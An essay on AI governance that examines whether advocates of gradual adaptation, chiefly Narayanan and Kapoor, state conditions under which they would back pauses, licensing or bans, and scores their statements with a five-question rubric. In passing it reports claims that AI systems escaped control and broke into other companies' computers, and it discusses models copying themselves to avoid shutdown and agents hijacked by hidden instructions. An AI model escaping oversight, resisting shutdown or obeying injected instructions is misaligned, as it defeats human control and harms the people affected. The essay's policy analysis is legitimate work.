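# Whether defenders of gradual adaptation to AI say what would make them support drastic measures

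## The dispute over gradual adaptation and drastic measures

Incrementalism in AI policy is the view that society should handle advanced AI through gradual adaptation and correction, without central control. Incrementalists expect the technology to cause harm, and they want governments to respond with safety rules for particular industries, stronger defences against cyberattack and better information about what goes wrong. They oppose drastic measures, meaning a pause, a ban, a compulsory licence or a binding cap on developing or releasing AI systems. Their opponents include AI researchers, members of the U.S. Congress and some employees of the leading AI companies, who think the most capable systems could do irreparable harm.

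The advice "adapt, do not pause" may mean "not yet" or "never". People who mean "not yet" think the evidence so far does not justify a drastic measure but different evidence would. People who mean "never" think no evidence would, perhaps because such measures cannot work or because no government has the right to impose them. Both groups would oppose the same bills today and would disagree only if matters got worse. A government relying on their advice can tell them apart in advance only if they say what observation would change it. Some writers at least give a time limit. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), for example, recommends avoiding overregulation "in the short term" while building up government.

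### Lindblom's case for small steps

The general argument for gradualism is much older than the dispute about AI. Charles Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, imagined an official who has to make policy on inflation. Under what Lindblom called the root method, the official ranks every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, then lists every possible policy, even abolishing all prices and markets, and picks the one that theory predicts will do best. Lindblom held that no field of policy had a theory good enough for this. Under his alternative, the branch method, the official compares a few options that differ only slightly from one another and from present policy, and asks what effects those differences would have. An official choosing between two juvenile court procedures this way needs no general theory of delinquency, because the results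 of earlier changes in procedure are a sufficient guide.

Lindblom argued that small steps avoid lasting mistakes because officials learn from past steps what similar steps will do, don't need forecasts beyond anyone's knowledge, test each prediction with the next step, and can often correct errors quickly. He admitted that the method has no built-in safeguard for all the values at stake, and that it can lead officials to overlook excellent policies that past steps don't suggest. Half a century later, Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism Dead yet Flourishing*, judged that Lindblom's critique of comprehensive analysis had held up well, but that his positive case for incrementalism had held up less evenly. The method's most important assumption for AI is that somebody will notice a mistake while there is still time to correct it. Court procedure easily meets that condition, but the two sides disagree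 about whether AI does.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known incrementalist position on AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires no "drastic policy interventions". They present this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

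Their forecast rests on a distinction between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to use the products. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because the gains came only when they redesigned whole factories around production lines. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in internal tests. In use it missed two thirds of cases, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make institutions slow to trust complex models with serious decisions. Even where little is at stake, many people can adopt a tool without using it much. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use made up only 0.5% to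 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than when researchers develop it. They add that the argument would hold even if progress in methods sped up without limit. Evidence that could change their minds would therefore have to concern how people use AI, because news of a more capable model does not by itself count against their argument.

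Misuse needs separate treatment, since a criminal can use a new tool without waiting for a hospital or a factory to reorganise. Kapoor and Narayanan agree in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who finds their economics persuasive but their view of safety too relaxed. They say their case on misuse depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Their main example is software that automatically searches for security flaws. Such tools have outperformed unaided humans for years and anyone can download them, yet they became core equipment for defenders, who know their own systems better than an intruder does. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that teenagers could take down major shopping sites for a time in the early days of the internet, and they do not expect the transition to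 AI to be smooth by default.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience to nonproliferation. Resilience is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. It can be built through early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Nonproliferation means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or by prohibiting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation cannot last, because knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that, while it lasts, it leaves society dependent on a few companies and a single line of defence, so one theft of a model's parameters could undo it.

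They also object on principle that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Evidence could answer this objection only by ending reasonable disagreement about the danger, so an incident would have to do more than show that the danger is probable.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their policy carries risks. Some measures that build resilience, such as encouraging the release of open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever appeared. (Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses human ability; Narayanan and Kapoor think the idea is incoherent as usually stated.) They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously "for now" and ask policymakers to be readier to change course if AI develops differently. On its face, their answer to drastic measures is "not yet".

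### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Thompson had called for "extraordinary" regulation without saying exactly what he meant, so Kapoor and Narayanan defined the term by three features. An extraordinary intervention tends to be precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that is expected but not yet demonstrated. It limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, as when a rule on releasing models burdens the company that makes a tool instead of the criminal who misuses it. It also bypasses the normal processes of government, typically through an emergency declaration or an executive order. A measure can be extraordinary without having all three features, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

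On this scale the two authors place voluntary testing before release fairly low, and they grant that it could give defenders time to prepare. They call export controls on AI chips a modest intervention, although their 2025 essay listed such controls as an example of nonproliferation. They place licensing and restrictions on open-weight models high. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, where control took enormous effort but could at least target enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck and that rivals can match the leading models within months, so restriction would gain a few months while requiring more and more state power.

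Kapoor and Narayanan therefore argue that people who propose extraordinary measures should say where they would stop, whether at limits on open-weight models, government approval of every release, or controls on where researchers may travel. If they cannot say, Kapoor and Narayanan think it reasonable to expect the proponents' demands to keep growing. Asking proponents for a limit is fair, and it is equally fair to ask people who oppose all these measures what would change their minds.

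### From transparency rules to a ban

The main proposals, from least to most restrictive, are transparency rules, testing before release, licensing, a compute cap, a pause and an outright ban.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency rules, which require developers to disclose information but do not restrict what they build or sell. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) describes American states' experiments with rules for the most capable models. The Stop Rogue AI Act of September 2026 is even milder. According to Common Dreams, it would have the federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents.

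Testing before release is a more demanding requirement. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) summarises a bill, introduced by Senator Josh Hawley in September 2025, that would set up a compulsory evaluation programme for advanced systems in the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for non-compliance. Testing becomes licensing, and a drastic measure, once the government can block the release of a system that fails.

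A government can also impose licensing without passing a licensing law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time.

A compute cap limits how much computation may be used to train a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty around one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. To make the cap enforceable, the treaty would also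 forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Two open-weight models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times the permitted computation. The cap would effectively halt development at frontier companies, as its drafters intend, possibly for decades.

A pause stops some activity until a date or an event. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. The most detailed proposal for a pause is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group of forecasters. It describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from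 2030 to 2040, and the group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments locate an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to licensed data centers that each side can inspect. They then raise a shared limit on AI capability together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI systems are about as capable as the best human minds, and use those systems to help make more powerful ones safe.

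The plan warns against going too slowly as well as too fast. The deal might collapse, cheaper hardware might make cheating easy, and a government that had hidden the remaining 1.5% of chips might use them to build a decisive advantage after more than a decade. Alexander contrasts this with the advice to "react to things as they come up". He thinks that approach will fail because events may move too quickly, and because nobody can regulate well without some idea of the outcome they want.

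A ban has no planned end. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would also ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, including the ability to deceive humans or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

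The same bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place, Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News as *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

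This order of severity does not always match Kapoor and Narayanan's three marks. The administration's requests of June 2026 forbade far less than the Sanders bill would, but they came from the executive alone, whereas the bill would have to pass through Congress. The mark about responsibility fits misuse, where one party builds the tool and another does the damage. It is harder to apply when the fear is that a system will escape its developer's control, because the developer is then the responsible party. The incrementalist's main remaining objection is therefore that the bill is precautionary, and its sponsors dispute that too. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a statement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had already escaped human control and broken into other companies' computers.

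## How to tell a named condition from a vague concession

When incrementalists discuss what would change their minds, they make four kinds of statement: concessions, belief updates, policy triggers and commitments.

A vague concession admits that the speaker could be wrong without saying what would show it. An example is "We may have misjudged AI, and we will keep an open mind." This may be sincere, but no event would oblige the speaker to act on it.

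In a belief update, the speaker names something that would change their view of the world, such as "If AI systems were running large companies without human help, I would stop calling AI a normal technology." Other people can check whether that has happened, but they still can't tell what the speaker would want a government to do. Someone can decide that AI is far more dangerous than they thought and still oppose a pause, perhaps because they expect rival countries to ignore it.

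An abandonment condition is any stated observation that would lead an incrementalist to support a drastic measure. The most specific form is a policy trigger, which specifies both the observation and the measure it would justify, as in "If an AI system escapes its developer and nobody can shut it down within a week, I will support compulsory licences."

A commitment also binds whoever makes it. Legislators can write a condition into law, and a company can adopt a rule that its board or a regulator enforces. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, suggests that governments sign a treaty now and activate its restrictions if AI systems reach agreed danger levels. One critic asked whether this meant racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop. Scholars and columnists can stake little except their reputations, so a policy trigger is about the most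 anyone can ask of them.

### What small steps depend on

Incrementalists who want to name a condition can start with the assumptions behind their own method. The political scientist Yehezkel Dror replied to Lindblom in 1964 that small steps work only if present policy is tolerable and both the problem and the means of dealing with it stay much the same. Okuda explains Dror's reasoning in *Public Policies to “Keep the Game Going”*. If the results of present policy are unsatisfactory, a slightly different policy is not worth having. If the nature of the problem or the available means have changed, past experience may be a poor guide.

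Each condition suggests something to watch for in AI. Present policy would stop being tolerable if AI did more damage than people would put up with. The problem would stop being continuous if AI caused a kind of harm that no existing institution had experience handling. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity largely to argue that this has not happened and probably won't. The means would change if a tool that governments rely on, such as tracing an attack to a person, stopped working, or if a much better one appeared.

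In *The Ambitions of Policy Design*, Dryzek and Ripley (1988) cite a similar list from Dror of circumstances in which muddling through does badly: severe problems, rapid social change and changing values. They also question whether anyone can tell in advance that a step is small. A government that builds a short stretch of motorway may find it has to build a whole network, because the first stretch congests the roads leading to it.

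One reply from Lindblom's defenders is that critics such as Dror mistook incrementalism for conservatism. Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* argues that a preference for marginal changes implies nothing about how fast they follow one another or in which direction. An incrementalist could accept transparency rules one year, compulsory testing the next and licensing the year after without renouncing the method. Readers could still reasonably ask what observation would justify each step.

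Okuda reports that later incrementalists give the other reply, that no strategy works well when the risks are enormous and the situation is complex and changing fast. On this view, if Dror's conditions failed, that would show that small steps were doing badly, but not that a ban would do better. I think this is the best reason to keep belief updates separate from policy triggers.

### Signposts

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a procedure for finding the assumptions that a plan depends on and noticing when they fail. Planners at RAND, an American research institute, developed it for the U.S. Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead as the Cold War ended. Planners first list the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force significant changes in the plan. The Army's assumption that American long-range weapons would be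 effective was important, because the plan made little sense otherwise. The Army also assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, but this was not an important assumption, because it would have operated in much the same way without them.

The same distinction applies to AI. For Narayanan and Kapoor, slow adoption is an important assumption in this sense and slow research is not.

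The planners next ask which important assumptions could plausibly fail during the period the plan covers. Dewar and colleagues insist on asking what could happen, because analysts tend to start predicting what will happen instead. Few people would have picked the disappearance of the Soviet threat as the most likely reason for American troops to leave Europe. An incrementalist can likewise name a condition that they think is very unlikely to be met.

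The planners then define signposts for each vulnerable assumption. These are events or thresholds that clearly indicate that the assumption's vulnerability has changed. A signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake, and the planners should work out who will monitor it. Ambiguity is usually the harder problem. In one imagined future, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention would not have shown that this was happening, and even seven in a row might not have been enough. The planners had to judge what collection of events would count.

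Royal Dutch/Shell offers a clearer example of a named condition. The oil company was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic, which would pay only if gas prices stayed high, and cheap Soviet gas could bring them down. Its planners identified in advance several people who might lead a Soviet opening to the West, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Agenbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Agenbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser.

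Most AI incidents resemble the UN interventions. Incrementalists already expect AI to cause some harm, so another cyberattack gives them little reason to change their minds unless they have said beforehand how many attacks, or how serious an attack, would be too much.

The procedure ends with actions to protect the assumptions and to prepare for their failure. Dewar and colleagues add that planners can safely wait to act if they expect a warning early enough to complete the action, or if they could act quickly after the assumption failed. Otherwise, planners should consider acting now.

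### If-then commitments

A signpost shows planners that an assumption may be failing, but a policy trigger must also specify the response. Holden Karnofsky described a way to combine the two in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, if an AI model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and developers will delay the model if necessary until they are. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published similar frameworks.

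Karnofsky's main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%, and that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet these requirements should not deploy the model or even keep it.

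Nobody can test this capability directly, since the ideal experiment would have novices build real weapons. Researchers can instead give novices laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, or test what a model knows about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from having the capability, but one that passes may still be unable to guide a novice through the whole process. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer, so that the protections become compulsory when tests show the capability is near.

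People who disagree about the future can accept the same if-then commitment. Someone who expects the capability never to arrive gives up little by agreeing, beyond having to run tests. This weakens one excuse for not naming a condition, that the danger is too remote to discuss. Karnofsky grants that such commitments suit some risks better than others. He thinks harms that build up through many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and that it may be best to notice and react to them as they occur. He also acknowledges that some people think weighing pros and cons in advance will never be useful.

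Someone can accept an if-then commitment without supporting a drastic measure, because the protection it requires may be only better security at one company, adopted voluntarily. If a regulator enforced the same rule and could block a release, the rule would become a binding limit of the kind that incrementalists oppose.

### Five questions to ask of any statement

These older methods suggest five questions. What would people observe? What threshold would it have to reach? Who judges whether the condition has been met? Which measure would the author then support? What further preconditions does the author attach?

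Two invented statements show the difference the answers make. The weak one reads: "If AI ever became truly dangerous, we would of course have to consider stronger action, provided the evidence was clear and the action would work." The strong one reads: "Suppose the UK AI Security Institute runs a trial in which novices attempt a harmless laboratory substitute for making a pathogen. If at least 10% succeed with an AI model's help, and that is at least twice the success rate of a control group with only the internet, I will support requiring a licence to release the weights of any model that capable, whatever other countries do." Each statement gets a point for every answer that someone other than its author could check.

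| Question | Weak statement | Strong statement |
|---|---|---|
| What is observed? | AI that is "truly dangerous", which is a verdict and not an event (0) | Novices' results in a laboratory trial (1) |
| At what threshold? | None (0) | 10% success, and twice the control group's rate (1) |
| Who judges? | Nobody named (0) | The UK AI Security Institute (1) |
| Which measure follows? | Considering "stronger action", which could mean forming a committee (0) | A compulsory licence for releasing weights (1) |
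| What further preconditions? | Clear evidence and an action that works, both left to the author's judgement (0) | None, and the statement rules out waiting for other countries (1) |
| Total | 0 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

A high score means that other people could hold the author to the statement. It doesn't mean that the condition is wise, and critics might think 10% much too high. The score also doesn't measure how binding a statement is, since a newspaper column can be more exact than a law.

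If an author proposes to wait for results, the threshold should include a date. Dryzek and Ripley point out that when theory is weak, which is the usual reason for preferring small steps, officials can't use it to work out how long to wait before they call a policy a failure. "Let us see whether the courts can handle it" therefore has no threshold without a deadline.

Authors also need to fix the threshold before the event. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, another LessWrong post, asks readers to imagine the conditions for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as AI behaviour that looks deceptive or misaligned. It argues that AI systems have since met or nearly met all of them, so companies should pause. But anyone writing a condition afterwards can choose events they know have occurred. Incrementalists can just as easily do the opposite and say after each incident that they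 had something worse in mind.

Preconditions can undo an otherwise exact statement. Karnofsky describes "escape clauses", under which a company may drop its commitments if a competitor without such commitments is close to building more capable models. Outsiders can at least try to check whether such a clause applies. But a condition is empty if its author believes the precondition can never be met. Someone who promises to support a pause once inspectors can verify it worldwide, while arguing elsewhere that worldwide verification is impossible, is in practice saying they would never support one.

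### Common misreadings

The easiest mistake is to read a forecast as a policy trigger. A writer may predict that AI will not replace most programmers before 2035. If it does, the prediction was wrong, but the writer never promised to support a pause.

A podcast guest who says "sure, at that point I'd want to shut it down" has named a measure, and the remark belongs in the record. But the guest may have been improvising and isn't bound by the remark, so it falls short of a commitment. It carries more weight if the guest later repeats it in writing or includes it in a policy proposal.

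An incrementalist who has named no condition may simply never have been asked for one. Dewar and colleagues found that organisations rarely write down all their important assumptions, and they advise planners to consult speeches, articles and testimony as well as the plan itself, and to talk to its authors. The same search is necessary before concluding that an incrementalist has named no condition. The absence of a condition is stronger evidence of refusal when someone has asked for one directly and the incrementalist has answered a different question.

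A report that somebody "would support regulation if things got worse" is of little use unless it specifies the measure, because the same person might accept compulsory testing after one serious incident, accept licensing only after several, and oppose a ban whatever happened.

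## What the authors of "AI as Normal Technology" have said

Narayanan and Kapoor have named quite a few things that would change their minds, most of them during 2025. More than half of the main statements are belief updates about what AI is like and how fast it spreads, which leave open what governments should do. Only one is a policy trigger, which Narayanan gave in conversation when answering a question about a trial in which AI helps teenagers make smallpox.

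### Why a probability can't be the threshold

The simplest condition for supporting drastic measures would be a probability threshold, such as "I will support a pause if the chance of human extinction from AI rises above 5%." Narayanan and Kapoor ruled this out before they wrote about normal technology. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

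One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and a different choice of records might change the estimate by 20%. Extinction from AI has no similar cases. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but nobody can learn from either whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

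Another way to estimate a risk is to use a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how their frequency falls with size. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

That leaves personal judgement, and people's estimates vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. After the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other, the estimate of an AI expert at the 75th percentile was still at least 100 times that of a forecasting specialist at the 25th.

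A good track record doesn't show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who predict different sets of events. Both know every true probability, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, each would have to make about 100 million forecasts before the more accurate one had a 95% chance of scoring higher. A forecaster who regularly gives one-in-a-million events a 1% chance could therefore have an excellent record.

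Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute applies the same objection to cost-benefit analysis, because the effects of each policy are as uncertain as the risk. It also calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. Narayanan and Kapoor mean that the true risk may be zero and that more research could settle the matter. They compare the risk to that of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the question.

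This seems to leave room for a condition under which Narayanan and Kapoor would support drastic measures, because research could also show that the danger is real. But they think evidence is unlikely to resolve the disagreement between the two camps. Given their principle about contested beliefs, even evidence that convinced them might not justify a licence or a ban.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to probabilities is sound for numbers that come from guesswork, but it doesn't rule out every numerical threshold. Some thresholds could rest on measured frequencies, such as the share of novices who complete a laboratory task with an AI model's help or the share of hospital decisions that doctors leave to software.

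### The essay of April 2025

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor ask policymakers to improve their "readiness to change course if the trajectory of AI changes". This advice is about resilience measures they think could backfire, such as having several regulators instead of one and encouraging open models. Changing course would presumably mean scaling back these measures, which is much less drastic than a pause. They don't say what a changed trajectory would look like, how large the change would have to be or who would decide it had happened. This vague concession scores 0 out of 5.

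Narayanan and Kapoor are more specific about cyberattacks, saying that restricting the spread of tools that find security flaws would be counterproductive unless the offense-defense balance changes. Other people can watch for such a change. It would remove one objection to restrictions, but Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't necessarily support them, because the essay's other arguments against nonproliferation would remain.

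The essay also makes predictions to test whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor think people already perform close to the limit at many tasks, because the world is partly random and some error is unavoidable. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They criticise an earlier study that tested whether people could be persuaded to give up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. Success at that is weak evidence that AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

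Forecasting is the easier of the two to check, because election forecasts can be compared with results. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't put a number on "meaningfully", and they admit that they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as misjudging one's own confidence. They later explained that human performance can also change. People forecast better with better polls and training, and AI may help to improve both, which would raise the standard that AI has to beat to refute the prediction.

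"AI as Normal Technology" argues that controlling AI is much easier if AI systems are never far more capable than people who have AI to help them, and easier still if fears of superhuman persuasion are unfounded. If either prediction failed, the paper's case that AI can be controlled would be weaker, but the paper doesn't tie any policy to such a failure.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends most on the assumption that adoption will be slow, so the most useful signpost would have been about adoption. They acknowledge that companies might adopt AI for serious decisions too quickly for regulators to intervene, and they call the adoption rate of new applications a key metric to track, but they don't say what rate would worry them.

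### The conversation with Ajeya Cotra

Narayanan went further when Ajeya Cotra questioned him in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published by the magazine Asterisk in April 2025. Cotra is a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy who works on how the world can prepare for extremely advanced AI. The two looked for observations that would show which of them was right. Narayanan held that AI has to learn many tasks by doing them in real organisations, which limits how fast it can improve. Cotra feared that AI could learn most of what it needs inside the companies that build it, and then affect everyone else with little warning.

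Narayanan first said it would count against his speed limit if training on games and simulations carried over to open-ended tasks in the real world. He would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even one too slow and expensive to sell, because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He also suggested as evidence a skill developed almost entirely in a laboratory, such as drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.

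He didn't want to turn any of this into a yes-or-no forecasting question. He preferred to collect many indicators and have people judge which worldview they fitted better. That is a reasonable way to compare worldviews, but it doesn't specify a threshold or who should judge, and a policy trigger needs both.

A demonstration that a model could copy itself, which many AI safety researchers might have proposed as a condition, would also give Narayanan no reason to change his policy. After Cotra mentioned AI systems that could survive in the wild and avoid being shut down, he said that people should assume every model will be able to escape and copy itself, and that safety should not depend on this being difficult. He thought that letting weak models spread gives society a chance to build something like an immune system before stronger ones arrive.

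#### A shift toward attackers

Cotra asked whether there was any level of AI capability that humanity would be better off not reaching, at least without years of preparation. Narayanan said the answer depended on information nobody had yet. If attackers gained on defenders in cybersecurity as AI became more capable, that would suggest such a level existed, "so maybe we should consider where to apply the brakes". He saw no such evidence in any field at the time.

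This statement goes beyond the essay by connecting the observation to slowing AI down. It is a tentative condition for abandoning gradual adaptation, but it is too vague to trigger a policy, since "the brakes" could mean almost any restriction and he proposed only to consider them.

Cotra then asked what would show that the balance was shifting. Narayanan gave no figure but described how to get one. He pointed to the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA that ended in 2016. Automated systems attacked one another and defended themselves, and the defending systems had to respond within seconds and protect a whole complex system on their own. As far as he knew, nobody had repeated the competition. He wanted similar evaluations to run continuously so that people could see the balance changing. Anyone who ran them could turn his remark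 into a usable condition by choosing how much worse defenders would have to do against attackers.

He was less willing to discuss AI systems that could run companies. He doubted that the idea made sense, because success in business depends on an edge over competitors, who could use the same AI. He agreed that companies would come to depend on AI, but expected this to take decades. He thought no one could usefully think about a world of companies run entirely by AI, so he named no condition involving such companies that would make him support drastic measures.

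#### The smallpox trial

Cotra and Narayanan agreed that the world was badly prepared for biological weapons even without AI. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine a randomised trial showing that AI could guide random high-school students through making smallpox, including ordering DNA fragments and getting past the suppliers' identity checks. If this happened in 2025, she asked, would he support pausing AI development until suppliers had closed the gaps and tests showed that AI could no longer do this?

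At first he avoided the choice. He hoped regular testing would show the danger approaching, so governments could respond gradually. He also thought, with low confidence, that governments should focus on other obstacles to making a weapon, such as by screening materials and checking who buys them. He considered a pause one of the least effective ways to reduce the risk.

Cotra then asked what should happen to AI development if, by bad luck, the very first trial gave this result. Securing the supply chain might be the right solution, she said, but what should happen in the meantime? Narayanan replied that a pause could matter only if open models were not competitive with the most advanced ones. If that was true, if a pause would affect attackers' access, and if the evidence was compelling enough, "then I could see some version of a pause being warranted."

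This is a policy trigger, because it names both an observation and a drastic measure. It still scores only 2 out of 5:

- **Observation.** A randomised trial with novices is something other people could check, so it earns a point.
- **Threshold.** Narayanan asks for "sufficiently compelling" evidence and doesn't say how many students would have to succeed. Nobody can run the trial with real smallpox, as Karnofsky noted of such tests generally, so people would argue about what a harmless substitute had shown.
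- **Judge.** He names nobody.
- **Measure.** A pause earns a point, somewhat generously, since "some version" could mean holding back one model or stopping all training.
- **Preconditions.** Researchers can compare open models with the leading ones. Whether a pause would keep attackers from getting help is a matter of judgement, and anyone who disliked the idea could judge that it wouldn't.

Cotra raised a further difficulty with the condition about open models. If the trial took place in 2027, people might wish they had restricted open models in 2025. She found the question confusing, because open models help outsiders see what AI can do and study its safety. Narayanan saw some value in having the option but doubted that future risks justified restrictions now. He first wanted to know whether would-be attackers lacked advice that AI could give them, and how restrictions compared with other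 defences in cost and effectiveness. He also thought governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they restricted people's freedom because of speculative risks, and pointed to the backlash against California's AI safety bill SB 1047, which he considered a relatively weak measure.

These answers could rule out a pause just when the evidence for one arrived. Narayanan wouldn't restrict open models before seeing the evidence, and if open models had caught up by then, he would think a pause pointless. His condition could still be met, because open models might lag if developers found them too expensive to train or chose not to release them. But he and Kapoor also want governments to encourage open releases, and the more that policy succeeds, the less likely the condition is to be met.

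#### Evidence from inside AI companies

Cotra asked Narayanan why he expected enough warning, and he gave three reasons. He thought progress would be continuous by default, and that well-designed research could help make it continuous. He also thought that without this assumption, the argument for intervention would have the same structure as a demand for costly preparations in case aliens landed tomorrow. He wanted people who call for intervention to propose a continuous measure tied to the real world, and admitted that he needed to think more about how to make this concrete.

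Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine seeing everything that AI companies do internally, including their trials of how much AI speeds up their staff. In her scenario, he would find employees rapidly deferring to AI across broad areas of work, with AI systems reaching the level of team leader, handling purchasing decisions and moving large amounts of money. He said that this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed.

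He then used the example to argue for transparency. He said that requiring companies to disclose how they use AI restricts them far less than banning open models, and asked why anyone was advocating a ban if they couldn't achieve disclosure. He didn't say what he would want governments to do if disclosure revealed what Cotra feared. This is a change in his beliefs, but an important one, because he and Kapoor had treated events inside AI companies as having little direct effect on society in the essay.

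Cotra also asked about a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 and could send emails and book flights well enough that Narayanan would want to use it. He said that this would "definitely be a big shift". He recalled that people had expected such agents within a week of GPT-4's release, and had then discovered half a dozen barriers, including unreliability, cost and attacks that hide malicious instructions in what an agent reads. He said he would significantly change his evaluation if developers overcame all of these barriers within a year or two, even for one application.

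This is the easiest of Narayanan's statements to Cotra to check, because it specifies a product and a date, but it has little to do with drastic measures. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so someone can accept one without the other. A useful assistant would be evidence against the claim that AI spreads slowly, but much weaker evidence about whether people can control AI, which doesn't look particularly hard to them.

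### The guide of September 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor published the guide in their newsletter, where it answered common misunderstandings of the essay. They argue that much of what limits AI's power lies outside the technology. They therefore don't expect recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because an AI system can't remove those limits by improving its own design. They say a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their views.

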